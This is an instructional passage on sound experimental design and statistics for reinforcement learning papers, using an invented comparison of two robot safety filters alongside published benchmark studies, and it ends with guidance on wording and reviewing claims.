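Patterson and colleagues recommend, at a minimum, trying the same number of settings for every method during tuning. If one method has a single parameter and gets six values, a method with two parameters could get three values of one and two of the other. They concede that no procedure makes tuning perfectly fair, because researchers know their own method better than any baseline. In one of their examples, a new algorithm easily beat DQN at landing a simulated spacecraft, but DQN was using settings chosen for a different task and did much better after retuning. Researchers can reduce this bias by using tasks on which the baseline's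 own designers reported good results. They can also give their own method a handicap, such as a smaller network, and see whether it still wins.

Methods should be compared after the same number of training steps, rather than the same number of episodes. In a maze, one learner may explore for 9,999 steps before first reaching the goal, while another gets there in 100, so after one episode each, the first has had about a hundred times as much experience. Even with equal steps, methods may use the data differently. When Tomilin and colleagues compared PPO with SAC on their CRAX tasks, both had 500 million steps, but SAC reused each recorded step about 16 times. On one task, a run took 41 minutes with SAC and 13 with PPO.

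The safety target matters because making a method safer usually lowers its reward. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOLag, a Lagrangian method, with cost limits of 15, 25 and 35. Tightening the limit from 25 to 15 lowered the reward much more than loosening it to 35 raised it. PPOLag would therefore seem much worse to a researcher who set the limit at 15 than to one who set it at 25. For filters, researchers can vary the safety margin around obstacles and compare success rates at equal collision rates.

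### Which baselines to include

A small study needs at least three baselines, because each answers a different question.

| Baseline | In the invented study | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| A simple one | The robot without a filter | Is the course hard enough to need a filter? |
| A strong, well-tuned one | G after a search over 40 settings | Is F better than what users already have? |
| The method without its new part | F with adaptation switched off, tuned in the same way | Does adaptation make the difference? |

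Simple baselines also help readers understand a score. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* describes a paper that one of its authors submitted about a program that played the card game hearts. The program did well against people and against the best search program, but a reviewer wanted to see it play against an opponent that moved at random. That comparison showed that both the new program and the search program were very strong.

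Researchers can estimate an upper limit on a new method's performance by testing a baseline that has information the method lacks. For Method F, this baseline could be a filter that is always given the robot's exact mass. If F had nearly as few collisions as this filter, better adaptation could reduce its collisions only slightly.

Testing a method's new component in more than one existing algorithm is often more useful than comparing the method with more rivals. For a new way of choosing which old data to replay, Patterson and colleagues suggest adding it to two existing algorithms and comparing each with its original version. Both comparisons test the new component.

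### Counting episodes or training runs

F had no collisions in 500 evaluation episodes and G had six. Fisher's exact test gives the probability that chance alone would divide the collisions at least this unevenly. If the choice of filter made no difference, any six of the 1,000 episodes would be equally likely to contain the collisions, and the probability that all six were G's would be

C(500, 6) / C(1000, 6) = 0.015.

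A result of 6 to 0 in the other direction would be just as extreme, so the two-sided p-value is about 0.03.

The researchers could instead count the controllers that had any collision, which gives none of five for F and two of five for G. The probability that both were G's by chance is

C(5, 2) / C(10, 2) = 10/45 = 0.22,

and the two-sided p-value is about 0.44.

Both calculations are correct, but they support different claims. Counting episodes supports a claim about the ten trained controllers, such as that the five F controllers collide less often on this course than the five G controllers, while counting training runs supports a claim about the algorithms. Patterson and colleagues compare a trained agent to an individual rat and an algorithm to a subspecies. If we sent the same ten rats through a maze 100 times each, we would learn a lot about those rats but much less about their subspecies.

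With five seeds each, the test could have detected only a very large difference between F and G, so a p-value of 0.44 does not show that they are equally safe. If F had no collisions, at least four of G's five controllers would have to collide for the p-value to fall below 0.05. If the observed proportions held with 15 seeds each, with collisions in none of F's controllers and six of G's, the p-value would be 0.02.

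### Intervals for the difference

An interval for the difference shows how large F's advantage could be, which a p-value does not. Patterson and colleagues prefer such intervals partly because, with enough runs, even a negligible difference gives a small p-value. Readers may also mistake a p-value of 0.05 for a 5% chance that the finding is wrong, when under plausible assumptions that chance can be as high as 26%.

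F's collision rate was 1.2 percentage points lower than G's. If the episodes are independent, combining the Wilson intervals for the two rates gives a 95% interval from 0.2 to 2.6 points for the difference.

For a claim about the algorithms, the data are five rates per method. F's are all zero, and G's are 5%, 1%, 0%, 0% and 0%. G's rates have a standard deviation of 2.17 points, so the standard error of their mean is 2.17/√5 = 0.97. With five seeds, the multiplier for a 95% interval is 2.78, from the *t*-distribution, and the interval is

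1.2 ± 2.78 × 0.97, or −1.5 to 3.9 percentage points.

The data are therefore compatible with F being clearly better than G or somewhat worse. The interval is only approximate because the *t*-distribution is meant for bell-shaped variation and G's rates are very lopsided.

Researchers often use a multiplier of 1.96 instead, as in *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026). This works with many seeds but makes the interval too narrow with few. Even if the results follow a bell curve, a "95%" interval calculated this way contains the true mean only 88% of the time with five seeds and 81% with three.

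### Pairing the seeds

Some seeds are harder than others, for example because the robot starts in awkward positions. If both methods face the same starting positions, researchers can subtract one result from the other for each seed, which removes much of this variation. Suppose F and G had these success rates on task A, with the same means as in the invented study:

| Seed | F | G | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
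| 1 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 0.14 |
| 3 | 0.95 | 0.79 | 0.16 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.74 | 0.17 |
| Mean | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

Pairing the results by seed narrows the 95% interval for the difference from 0.09–0.21 to 0.13–0.17, because both methods did worse on the harder seeds and the difference between them barely changed from seed to seed. Pairing would not narrow the interval for collisions, because F had none with any seed and the differences are therefore G's collision rates.

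Two programs given the same seed can still place the robot differently, which leaves their runs unpaired. If one program has a larger network, it draws more random numbers to set the initial weights, so it places the robot using different numbers. Patterson and colleagues therefore recommend separate random number generators for the learner and the environment.

### Choosing among many tasks and measures

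Every extra comparison adds a chance of error, as with the nine bounds in the CORE-RL certificate. Researchers can again correct for this by dividing the threshold, here a p-value of 0.05, by the number of comparisons (the Bonferroni correction). The invented study compared F and G on collisions and two success rates, so the threshold would be 0.05/3 ≈ 0.017. The p-value of 0.03 for collisions would be too high, even if the claim were only about the ten trained controllers.

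Researchers can also mislead readers by choosing which tasks to report after seeing the results. In *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning*, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of random noise added to a simulated robot's actions to make it explore, one drawn anew at every step and one that drifts gradually. They found no meaningful difference over 28 tasks, with 30 final runs on each. The drifting noise did better on ten tasks, though by a large margin on only one. A paper that reported only those ten could have recommended the drifting noise.

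To avoid this, researchers can choose one main measure and a list of tasks in advance. They can still report everything else, as long as they say which comparisons they planned.

### How often small comparisons get the ranking wrong

In 2021, Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues drew wide attention to the problem with *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice*. They ran each of the algorithms they studied 100 times on Atari games, then repeatedly sampled from these runs as many as the original papers had used (5, 10 or 20). The median scores in those papers were often far above or below what the algorithms achieve on average, and medians remained quite uncertain even with 50 runs. They recommended reporting intervals rather than significance thresholds, and the interquartile mean rather than the median. The interquartile mean averages the middle half of the results,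 and its intervals are much narrower.

The interquartile mean is risky for safety results because it leaves out the worst quarter of them. G's mean collision rate is 1.2%, but its interquartile mean is about 0.3% because it drops the controller with five collisions.

Patterson and colleagues (2024) measured how often small comparisons rank algorithms incorrectly. They ran four algorithms on six small tasks, with 250 runs for every setting, and treated the resulting ranking on each task as correct. They then simulated 10,000 papers, drawing a few of those runs at random for each. In each simulated paper, they tuned every algorithm separately for each task and ranked the algorithms.

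| Task | Wrong with 3 runs | With 10 runs | With 30 runs | With 100 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | 47% | 31% | 22% | 1% |
| Cartpole | 7% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Cliff World | 54% | 19% | 14% | 0% |
| Lunar Lander | 16% | 7% | 1% | 0% |
| Mountain Car | 22% | 9% | 7% | 0% |
| Puddle World | 18% | 16% | 8% | 0% |

The number of runs needed depends on the task. Ten were enough for Cartpole, where the learner balances a pole, but even 30 often gave a wrong ranking on Acrobot.

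Comparisons based on a few runs can mislead, partly because results may fall into two groups. With its default settings, DQN scored around 20 in about 70% of its runs on Cartpole and around 250 in the rest. With three seeds, there would be a 34% chance that every run was a low-scoring one. Tuning makes this worse because the setting that looks best after a few runs may just have been lucky.

Patterson and colleagues propose choosing one setting per algorithm for all six tasks. They chose it using three runs per setting on each task, then evaluated it with 250 new runs per task. The overall ranking was correct in all 10,000 simulated papers. The procedure took about 1,762 hours of processor time, compared with 2,208 for separate tuning with ten runs per setting. Besides the shared setting, two other things also helped: the final comparison had far more runs, and an overall ranking is easier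 to get right than six separate ones. Rankings on individual tasks were still less consistent.

When the settings were chosen on only two of the six tasks, the ranking varied widely, even with 100 runs per setting.

### The simulation by Jordan and colleagues

Jordan and colleagues studied how many seeds researchers need for reliable confidence intervals. They ran eight standard algorithms on 14 small environments, about 334,000 times for each algorithm-environment pair, and treated the averages as the true values. They then drew 1,000 smaller datasets for each of six sample sizes, from 10 to 1,000 seeds, and checked how often the intervals missed those values.

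The intervals come from the bootstrap, which repeatedly draws new samples of the same size from the recorded runs, with repeats allowed, and calculates the average of each. The middle 95% of those averages is the interval. With few seeds, the recorded runs may not include rare outcomes, and the interval is then too narrow. In an extreme case, all five of F's collision rates are zero, so every new sample would also be all zeros and the interval would run from zero to zero.

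Each algorithm's overall score is a weighted average over the environments. One version of the study gave every environment equal weight. Another used "adversarial" weights, chosen so that no algorithm can come first only because the weights suit it.

The paper is inconsistent about how many seeds the intervals need to be reliable. With adversarial weights, the text gives more than 10, while the graph's caption gives at least 10. With equal weights, the text gives more than 100, but the caption gives 50. The caption gives 100 for a third version, which uses adversarial weights for the environments but not for the algorithms used to scale the scores. The safer rule is the paper's own advice not to rely on bootstrap intervals with fewer than 100 seeds.

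Reliable intervals may still be too wide to show which algorithm is better. With 100 seeds, their average width was about 0.15 with equal weights and 0.18 with adversarial weights, on a scale that mostly runs from 0 to 1. The intervals with adversarial weights were reliable at small sample sizes because they were wide. Comparing fewer algorithms or using more environments made it easier to find the best one. The estimate of hundreds to thousands of seeds applies when the best algorithms perform similarly or no algorithm is best in every environment.

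The thresholds apply to average scores over these 14 environments. A comparison on a single task may need fewer than 100 seeds if one algorithm is far better than the other. But Jordan and colleagues point out that highly cited papers often use one, three or five seeds, and that reliable intervals would take at least 20 to 50 times more computing.

### What CRAX found

Tomilin and colleagues built CRAX to run safety tasks quickly on a graphics processor. They compared PPO, which ignores cost, with seven methods that take it into account. Each of the eight tasks has three difficulty levels, giving 24 conditions. They ran every method with ten seeds, for 500 million steps per run. A method counted as safe if its average cost per episode was below 25, and it won a condition if it had the highest reward among the safe methods.

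| Method | How it treats cost | Wins out of 24 | Safe conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Ignores it | 2 | 12% |
| PPOCost | Subtracts it from the reward | 1 | 50% |
| PPOLag | Adjusts a penalty until cost meets the limit | 2 | 96% |
| PPOPID | Adjusts the penalty more responsively | 1 | 79% |
| PPOSauté | Shows the controller its remaining cost budget | 1 | 25% |
| P3O | Raises the penalty while cost exceeds the limit | 8 | 71% |
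| FOCOPS | Restricts each update and bounds expected cost | 6 | 83% |
| CRPO | Switches between raising reward and lowering cost | 3 | 58% |

No method was best overall. P3O won most often, but PPOLag was safe most often. FOCOPS did well at navigation but barely learned to move forward in several walking tasks, so its low cost there is weak evidence of safe control. PPO won in two conditions because the task happened to keep its cost below 25.

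The ranking also depends on the exact cost threshold. On the easiest version of Point Goal, in which a point robot heads for goals among hazards, FOCOPS had the highest reward of any method, 37.2, but its cost of 25.1 was just over the limit. PPOLag ranked first with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9, just under the limit.

P3O looks worse if violations during training count. Tomilin and colleagues measured these violations for four methods on the easiest level. P3O exceeded the limit by the most on seven of the eight tasks, or tied where no method exceeded it. Someone training a real robot might therefore prefer a method with fewer wins.

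To find out how many seeds they needed, they ran every method 20 times on the easiest level of each task. They calculated the margin of error, which is half the width of the 95% interval, as a share of the mean.

| Seeds | Margin of error |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% of the mean |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | about 5% on the easiest tasks, 30% on the hardest |

The margin fell quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. But five seeds may not be enough, because a margin of 22% is too wide to distinguish two methods that differ by 10%. On two tasks, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20 because the first three runs happened to be similar, and a researcher could not have told from those runs alone that the result was uncertain.

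A single training setting also changed the ranking. PPO and the methods built on it limit how much each update can change the controller's behaviour, and the "clip" sets this limit. The main comparison used a clip of 0.3, taken from software tuned for walking without safety constraints. Tomilin and colleagues then tried 0.1 on the easiest level of three tasks, with three seeds and 300 million steps. FOCOPS does not use the clip. These are the rewards:

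| Task | PPOLag, clip 0.3 | PPOLag, clip 0.1 | FOCOPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Goal | 33.9 | 37.2 | 36.8 |
| Point Push | 25.3 | 81.2 | 50.3 |
| Reacher Reach | 38.0 | 108.7 | 112.9 |

In Point Push, where the robot pushes a block to a goal, FOCOPS earned twice as much reward as PPOLag with a clip of 0.3, but PPOLag was far ahead with a clip of 0.1. PPOPID and P3O improved as much as PPOLag, although their costs were slightly over the limit, at 25.1 and 25.9. In a separate search over its own settings, with 500 million steps, FOCOPS reached 71.2, still less than 81.2. On the other two tasks, the lower clip removed most or all of FOCOPS's lead.

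Point Push is one of the tasks on which three seeds gave too narrow an interval, so the exact scores are uncertain. But all three methods that use the clip gained about 50 points, which is unlikely to be luck. FOCOPS's win on this task in the main comparison therefore seems to depend on a clip setting that did not suit the other methods. Running more seeds with the same clip would only have made the misleading ranking look more certain.

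### Whether researchers can afford enough seeds

Jordan and colleagues argue that reliable rankings often require too much computation. They say researchers would need thousands of processor cores and algorithms that finish in a few minutes, and that the problem will grow as environments become more complex. This is one reason they favour experiments on how algorithms work.

Tomilin and colleagues argue that fast simulation makes thorough comparisons practical. CRAX reaches about a million steps per second on some tasks, and its highest speeds are 25 to 180 times those of Safety-Gymnasium. Their full evaluation took two weeks on one graphics processor, and they estimate that it would have taken almost a year with Safety-Gymnasium.

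Much of this disagreement depends on how many seeds are enough. Most of the CRAX results use ten. At the same speed, 100 seeds would take 20 weeks on one processor or two weeks on ten, which is feasible for some laboratories. A thousand seeds would take almost four years on one processor. Ten seeds are enough to show that no method dominates when the differences are large, but probably too few to rank methods that perform similarly.

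Fast simulation also helps only if a fast simulator can run the task. The simulator behind CRAX does not yet support some types of collision, and Tomilin and colleagues did not test methods that learn a model of the robot. For larger tasks that take hours per run, Jordan and colleagues are probably right.

The invented study is small enough to run with many seeds. Training and evaluating one method with 100 seeds would take 22 million steps. The robot takes ten steps a second, so an ordinary computer simulating it at 10 to 20 times real-time speed would need about 31 to 61 hours per method. Tuning G over 40 settings with two seeds each would take another 16 million steps. The researchers could therefore run a much better comparison of F and G.

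### What more seeds cannot fix

More seeds make an estimate more precise only for the tasks and settings in the study. With 1,000 seeds, the researchers would know almost exactly how a tuned F compares with an untuned G on a course with three fixed obstacles, but not how F compares with a tuned G or how the two methods compare on a course with ten obstacles.

A simple formula shows why. Suppose researchers draw *T* tasks at random from a large class and run both methods with *S* seeds on each. If the true difference between the methods varies from task to task with standard deviation τ, and from seed to seed with standard deviation σ, the standard error of the average difference is

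√(τ²/T + σ²/(T × S)).

More seeds shrink only the second term. If τ and σ are both 10 points, the standard errors are:

| Tasks | Seeds per task | Total runs per method | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 11.0 points |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10.0 points |
| 20 | 5 | 100 | 2.4 points |

Running five seeds on each of 20 tasks gives a much better estimate than running 1,000 seeds on one task, with a tenth as many runs. On a single task, 1,000 seeds are hardly better than five. Researchers who test only one task also cannot estimate τ, so they cannot tell from the data how much the result might change on other tasks.

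The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random sample, but researchers usually choose them by hand, often from tasks on which similar methods already work. Patterson and colleagues, like Hooker, doubt that researchers can infer much about other tasks from a ranking on a few chosen this way, because nobody has defined the full range of problems on which people might use an algorithm.

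## Writing the claim and reviewing it

A paper on Method F might add that its results are "reproducible". That word has three common meanings, and a study can be reproducible in one sense but not in the others.

| Meaning | What another researcher does | Outcome for the invented study |
|---|---|---|
| The same code gives the same numbers | Runs the original programs with the original seeds | F again has no collisions in evaluation, and G has six |
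| New seeds give similar numbers | Trains new controllers with the same programs on the same course | Uncertain, because each method had only five training runs |
| New tasks give the same conclusion | Compares F and G on other courses | Unknown, because the researchers tested one course |

### What releasing code achieves

Releasing code lets other people reproduce a paper's numbers if they use the same software versions, but those numbers can still be wrong. *ParallelCBF* (Ma, Yang and Lu, 2026) presents a software package for training drone controllers with a safety filter. In the first test of one controller, the program reported a collision in every episode. The logs showed that the drone was about 141 m from the nearest obstacle when the episode ended. The simulator had used the same label for hitting an obstacle and leaving the arena. Anyone who ran that code would have got the same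 incorrect 100% collision rate.

Results can also be correct but come from too few runs to support a conclusion. In *CivBench*, Andrews, Wilkinson and colleagues (2026) released the complete records of 23 games in which language models played Civilization VI, a strategy game, so other researchers can recompute the published measures without owning the game. But the models won only three games, and chance could easily explain the differences between the models (p = 0.53). Andrews and colleagues therefore call the 23 games a pilot and do not rank the models. A ranking would require many new games, each of which takes 2 to 8 hours and costs about $31 to $229.

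To let others try new seeds and new tasks, a small study should release these items:

| What to release | What others can do with it |
|---|---|
| Training and test scripts for every method, including baselines, that accept any seed | Train new controllers |
| The settings tried in tuning, their scores and the rule for choosing among them | Repeat the tuning, which may pick different settings |
| One line of results per episode, including failed and excluded runs | Compare new results with the original spread between seeds |
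| A course generator with adjustable obstacles, mass, speed and delay | Create new tasks |
| The trained controllers | Test them on new courses without retraining |
| A list of what each filter knows about the robot and which constants its designers set by hand | Adapt every filter fairly to a new robot |

For the invented study, the results file would have only 1,000 lines.

### What conferences and journals ask for

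NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, rejects papers submitted without its checklist. In the first item of the 2026 checklist, authors state whether the abstract and introduction accurately describe the paper's contributions and scope. The claims should "reflect how much the results can be expected to generalize to other settings", but those in the abstract on Method F do not.

The checklist also covers other details that a small study needs to report. If researchers tested a method on a few datasets or with a few runs, they should discuss how this limits their claims. They should explain what their error bars measure and whether the whole project took more computation than the published experiments. For Method F, reporting the extra computation would reveal the 16 million tuning steps. NeurIPS does not require researchers to release code, but they must give others a reasonable way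 to reproduce the results. It also instructs reviewers not to penalise honesty about limitations.

NeurIPS also has a category for negative results, which could suit a small counterexample like Baird's. The result must contradict a popular belief, and the paper must provide deeper analysis than just reporting that an experiment did not work as hoped.

Under the *Acceptance Criteria* of the journal *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), accurate and convincing evidence must support a paper's claims, and some of TMLR's readers must find the results interesting and clearly presented. If the evidence does not fully support a claim, researchers can run more experiments or scale back the claim. Reviewers must not reject a paper as insignificant because it does not set a new benchmark record.

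TMLR would probably reject a class report that only reruns published experiments, but it could accept a systematic study of whether a published method still works under other conditions.

Robotics venues give more weight to evidence from real machines. The *Instruction for Reviewers* for the 2026 Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) tells reviewers to be sceptical of strong real-world claims based only on simulation. But it asks them to apply this "fairly rather than mechanically", since simulation is sometimes the appropriate test. Results from a realistic driving simulator can show relevance to real robots in a way that results from the half-cheetah alone do not. CoRL's *Instruction for Authors* requires a limitations section that describes assumptions and failure modes, and reviewers should see a frank one as a sign of care. IEEE Transactions on Robot Learning's *Information for Authors*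 goes further and says the journal expects results on real hardware as well as in simulation.

The same paper on Method F could therefore suit TMLR but not a robotics journal. Rejection by the robotics journal would not mean that the claim was false.

### Constraints on generality

In 2017, the psychologists Simons, Shoda and Lindsay proposed that every empirical paper should include a statement of "constraints on generality". In it, researchers say which people, materials and procedures they expect their finding to apply to, and why. A later study that stays within those limits and gets a different result counts against the finding, while one that goes beyond them tests a wider claim than the original researchers made.

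An ordinary list of limitations often says only that a study was small. A statement of constraints is more useful because it makes predictions that others can test. In a robot study, the training runs and robots take the place of people, and the obstacle courses take the place of materials. The procedure includes the tuning and the amount of training. For the invented study, the statement could read:

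The collision counts describe ten trained controllers on one course. New training runs may give different counts, because controllers trained with Method G differed widely. The low count for Method F probably depends on its tuned settings, and may depend on obstacle spacing and the top speed of 1 m/s. The study provides no evidence about moving obstacles or about robots with more than twice the normal mass. The results should not depend on the computer that runs the simulation.

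Researchers should also put the most important of these limits in the abstract, because a careful statement on page eight does little good if the abstract still says that F is safe.

### A study that does not claim to beat its baseline

*When Validation Stops Learning* (Ma and Wu, 2026) is a good example of careful reporting. Ma and Wu study a "gate", a test that a newly trained version of a controller must pass before it can replace the current one. The new version passes only if fresh test episodes show, with high confidence, that it raises success on the newest task by at least 5 percentage points and loses at most 5 points on any earlier task.

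In this very simple simulator, a controller pushes an object once and succeeds if the object stops close enough to a target. The ten tasks differ in how far the object moves for a given push. The controller starts with two tasks and learns the other eight one by one, so 32 seeds give 256 possible updates.

One kind of gate uses Hoeffding's inequality, which needs to know only that each score lies within a certain range. Suppose a new version behaves exactly like the old one on earlier tasks. With three comparisons to make, this gate still needs 4,229 pairs of test episodes for each. Ma and Wu's gate runs both versions from the same starting conditions and counts how often one succeeds where the other fails. If this never happens, 117 pairs are enough to show that the new version has not lost more than 5 points. These are the results with up to 2,000 test episodes per update:

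| Rule | Updates accepted | Accepted updates that broke the conditions | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0 | none | 31.4% |
| Hoeffding gate | 0 | none | 31.4% |
| Paired gate | 95 | 0 | 59.6% |
| Train with replay and accept every update | 256 | 15 | 100% |

The Hoeffding gate never accepted a bad update because it never accepted any update. Ma and Wu therefore also report how often a gate missed an opportunity, meaning that it adopted no new version when at least one acceptable version was available. The paired gate missed 60.4% of its opportunities.

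The researchers used seeds 0 to 3 in a pilot to check the program and seeds 100 to 131 for the results. After the pilot, they changed the training procedure and added test conditions. If they had included the pilot seeds in the results, readers could suspect that they had changed the design until those seeds looked good. They later found a fault in the random numbers of a second experiment, corrected it and reran all 32 seeds. They disclose the fault and the rerun, and also that they added one baseline late.

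The confidence intervals come from resampling whole seeds rather than single updates. The eight updates in a seed are not independent, because an accepted update changes the controller that learns the next task. The interval for the paired gate's final success is 57.4% to 61.8%. It may be slightly too narrow, since bootstrap intervals can be unreliable with only 32 seeds.

Ma and Wu also state that zero observed violations do not establish a zero error rate. Even with no violations in 32 seeds, the chance that a new seed would include a bad accepted update could be as high as 8.9%.

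Finally, Ma and Wu do not claim that their gate is better than replay, which had much higher final success. Replay's 15 violations occurred because performance on the newest task improved too little, and none involved forgetting. Ma and Wu also point out that their simulator suits the paired gate, because one of the four candidate versions at each step leaves old behaviour unchanged. They propose a test on a harder set of robot tasks and say that failure there would limit the practical case for their gate.

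The main weakness is that the preprint's files do not include the code, the raw results or the outputs from before the rerun. Without the code, other researchers would have to rebuild the simulator, but the description is probably detailed enough for that. New seeds would then take little time to run, since the whole evaluation took 51 seconds.

### A registered prediction

Ma and colleagues recorded a prediction before collecting data for *ParallelCBF*. They planned 50,000 simulated flights with a scripted controller and wanted to keep the successful ones as training data. From a trial of 1,000 flights, they predicted that 60.70% would succeed. The actual share was 62.83%, and they reported the deviation for each type of scene:

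| Scene | Flights | Predicted success | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open space | 9,000 | 100.0% | 99.7% |
| One fixed obstacle | 18,000 | 72.5% | 73.6% |
| Several obstacles | 13,000 | 40.0% | 44.6% |
| Moving obstacle | 10,000 | 31.0% | 34.1% |

They had written down the prediction, so they could not later claim to have expected 62.83%. But they probably misread the deviations. They calculated that the result for several obstacles was 10.6 standard deviations above the prediction, and concluded that trials of this size can systematically underestimate success in harder scenes.

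This calculation treats the predicted 40% as exact. If the trial had the same mix of scenes as the main run, only 260 of its flights had several obstacles, so the prediction had a standard error of about 3 points. The deviation is then about 1.5 standard errors, which could easily be chance. A range would have been a better prediction. For the overall success rate, the trial supports a 95% range of about 58% to 63%, which contains the result.

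Ma and colleagues also decided in advance that a controller trained on these data would pass only if it succeeded in at least 85% of 200 test episodes. The first controller failed, and the software stopped the next stage of training. A second controller with a larger network never succeeded, because the drone left the arena in every episode. They report this plainly, and under the pass mark it can't be called a partial success.

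They do, however, count the lack of collisions in those 200 episodes as strong evidence for the safety filter, because such a poor controller should have been a hard test. But half of the episodes were in open space, and a drone that flies out of the arena may never get near an obstacle. Measuring how close the drone came to obstacles and how often the filter intervened, and repeating the run without the filter, would show whether the filter had prevented any collisions.

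The package can also store a registered plan's "hash", a short code that changes if anyone edits the file. The hash can show that the plan has not changed, but researchers have to publish the hash before the experiment to prove that they wrote the plan beforehand.

### Rewriting the claim about Method F

The original claim was that "F is safe and outperforms existing methods." The invented data support this version:

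> On one simulated course with three fixed obstacles, five controllers trained with Method F had no recorded collisions in 500 evaluation episodes (the 95% upper bound on these controllers' collision rate is 0.6%). Five controllers trained with Method G had six. F's settings were the best of 40, while G used its defaults. F had collisions in 40 of 5,000 training episodes. After training with double the mass, the success rate on the original task fell from 0.95 to 0.70 with F and from 0.80 to 0.72 with G.

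| Original wording | Change | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "F" | Five controllers trained with Method F | Nobody has tested the controllers that new training runs would produce |
| "is safe" | No recorded collisions in 500 episodes, with an upper bound | A count of zero does not prove a rate of zero, and contact between two recordings would not appear in the data |
| "is safe" | Adds the 40 training episodes with a collision | Readers may take "safe" to include learning |
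| "outperforms" | Gives the counts for both methods | Most of G's collisions came from one seed, so F may not be the better algorithm |
| "outperforms" | Adds success before and after the second task | F's lead on the original task disappeared |
| "existing methods" | Method G with its default settings | The researchers tested one baseline and did not tune it |
| No mention of the task | One simulated course with three fixed obstacles | The ranking may change on other courses |

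### Two mistakes in reviewing

A reviewer can accept an overly broad claim because all the numbers behind it are correct. F had zero collisions and G had six, so someone who checks only the tables won't notice that the abstract claims more than they support. Reviewers can catch this by listing the tasks, baselines and number of training runs before rereading the abstract.

The opposite mistake is to reject a well-supported narrow claim because the tasks are small. Before asking for a larger experiment, a reviewer should consider whether its result could contradict anything in the paper. Ma and Wu's finding that the Hoeffding gate needs 4,229 pairs follows from a formula, so no experiment on a larger robot could overturn it. The number of useful updates the paired gate accepts could change, however, because a large network may change its behaviour on old tasks with every update, and the gate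 would then need many more episodes. If Ma and Wu had claimed that their gate works well for large robots, a reviewer would have been right to ask for the larger experiment.

A reviewer may also believe a narrow claim but find it unimportant. This can be a good reason to reject a paper at a selective conference, but the review should give that reason instead of calling the evidence weak. Otherwise, the researchers may spend months on experiments that do not address the real objection.

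A reviewer's request should name the claim it concerns. For the invented study, "Test on more robots" gives little guidance. A more helpful request would be "The abstract says that F outperforms existing methods. Please tune G as thoroughly as F and add seeds, or limit the claim to G with default settings." TMLR asks reviewers to mark which changes are critical for acceptance and which would only strengthen the paper.

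### Questions for a reviewer

| Claim in the paper | Question to ask | Narrower claim if the answer is unsatisfactory |
|---|---|---|
| The method can do something | Could a bug or a wrong label explain the recorded case? | None, until the researchers rule out the error |
| A general belief is false | Does the counterexample meet all the conditions of that belief? | The belief fails under these other conditions |
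| A new component causes the improvement | Did the researchers remove only that component and tune both versions equally? | The complete method did better |
| The method is safe | How many training runs and episodes were there, and do the counts include training? | These controllers had no recorded violations in this test |
| The robot keeps its distance | Is this the distance between surfaces, and did the robot complete its task? | The recorded distance stayed above this value |
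| The method remembers earlier tasks | How well had it learned them in the first place? | Its score fell by this amount from this starting level |
| The method needs little data | Does the total include tuning and earlier data? | The final training run was short |
| The method beats its rivals | Did the rivals get the same tuning, information and data, and does the lead depend on one seed? | It beat these versions of these rivals in these runs |
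| The results are reproducible | Does this refer to the same code, new seeds or new tasks? | Others can recompute the published numbers |
| The method is broadly superior | Which class of tasks does this cover, and how did the researchers choose their sample? | The method did better on the listed tasks |

Reviewers should ask only about the paper's claims. A counterexample does not need a tuned baseline, and a controlled experiment on one mechanism does not need to beat the best published method.
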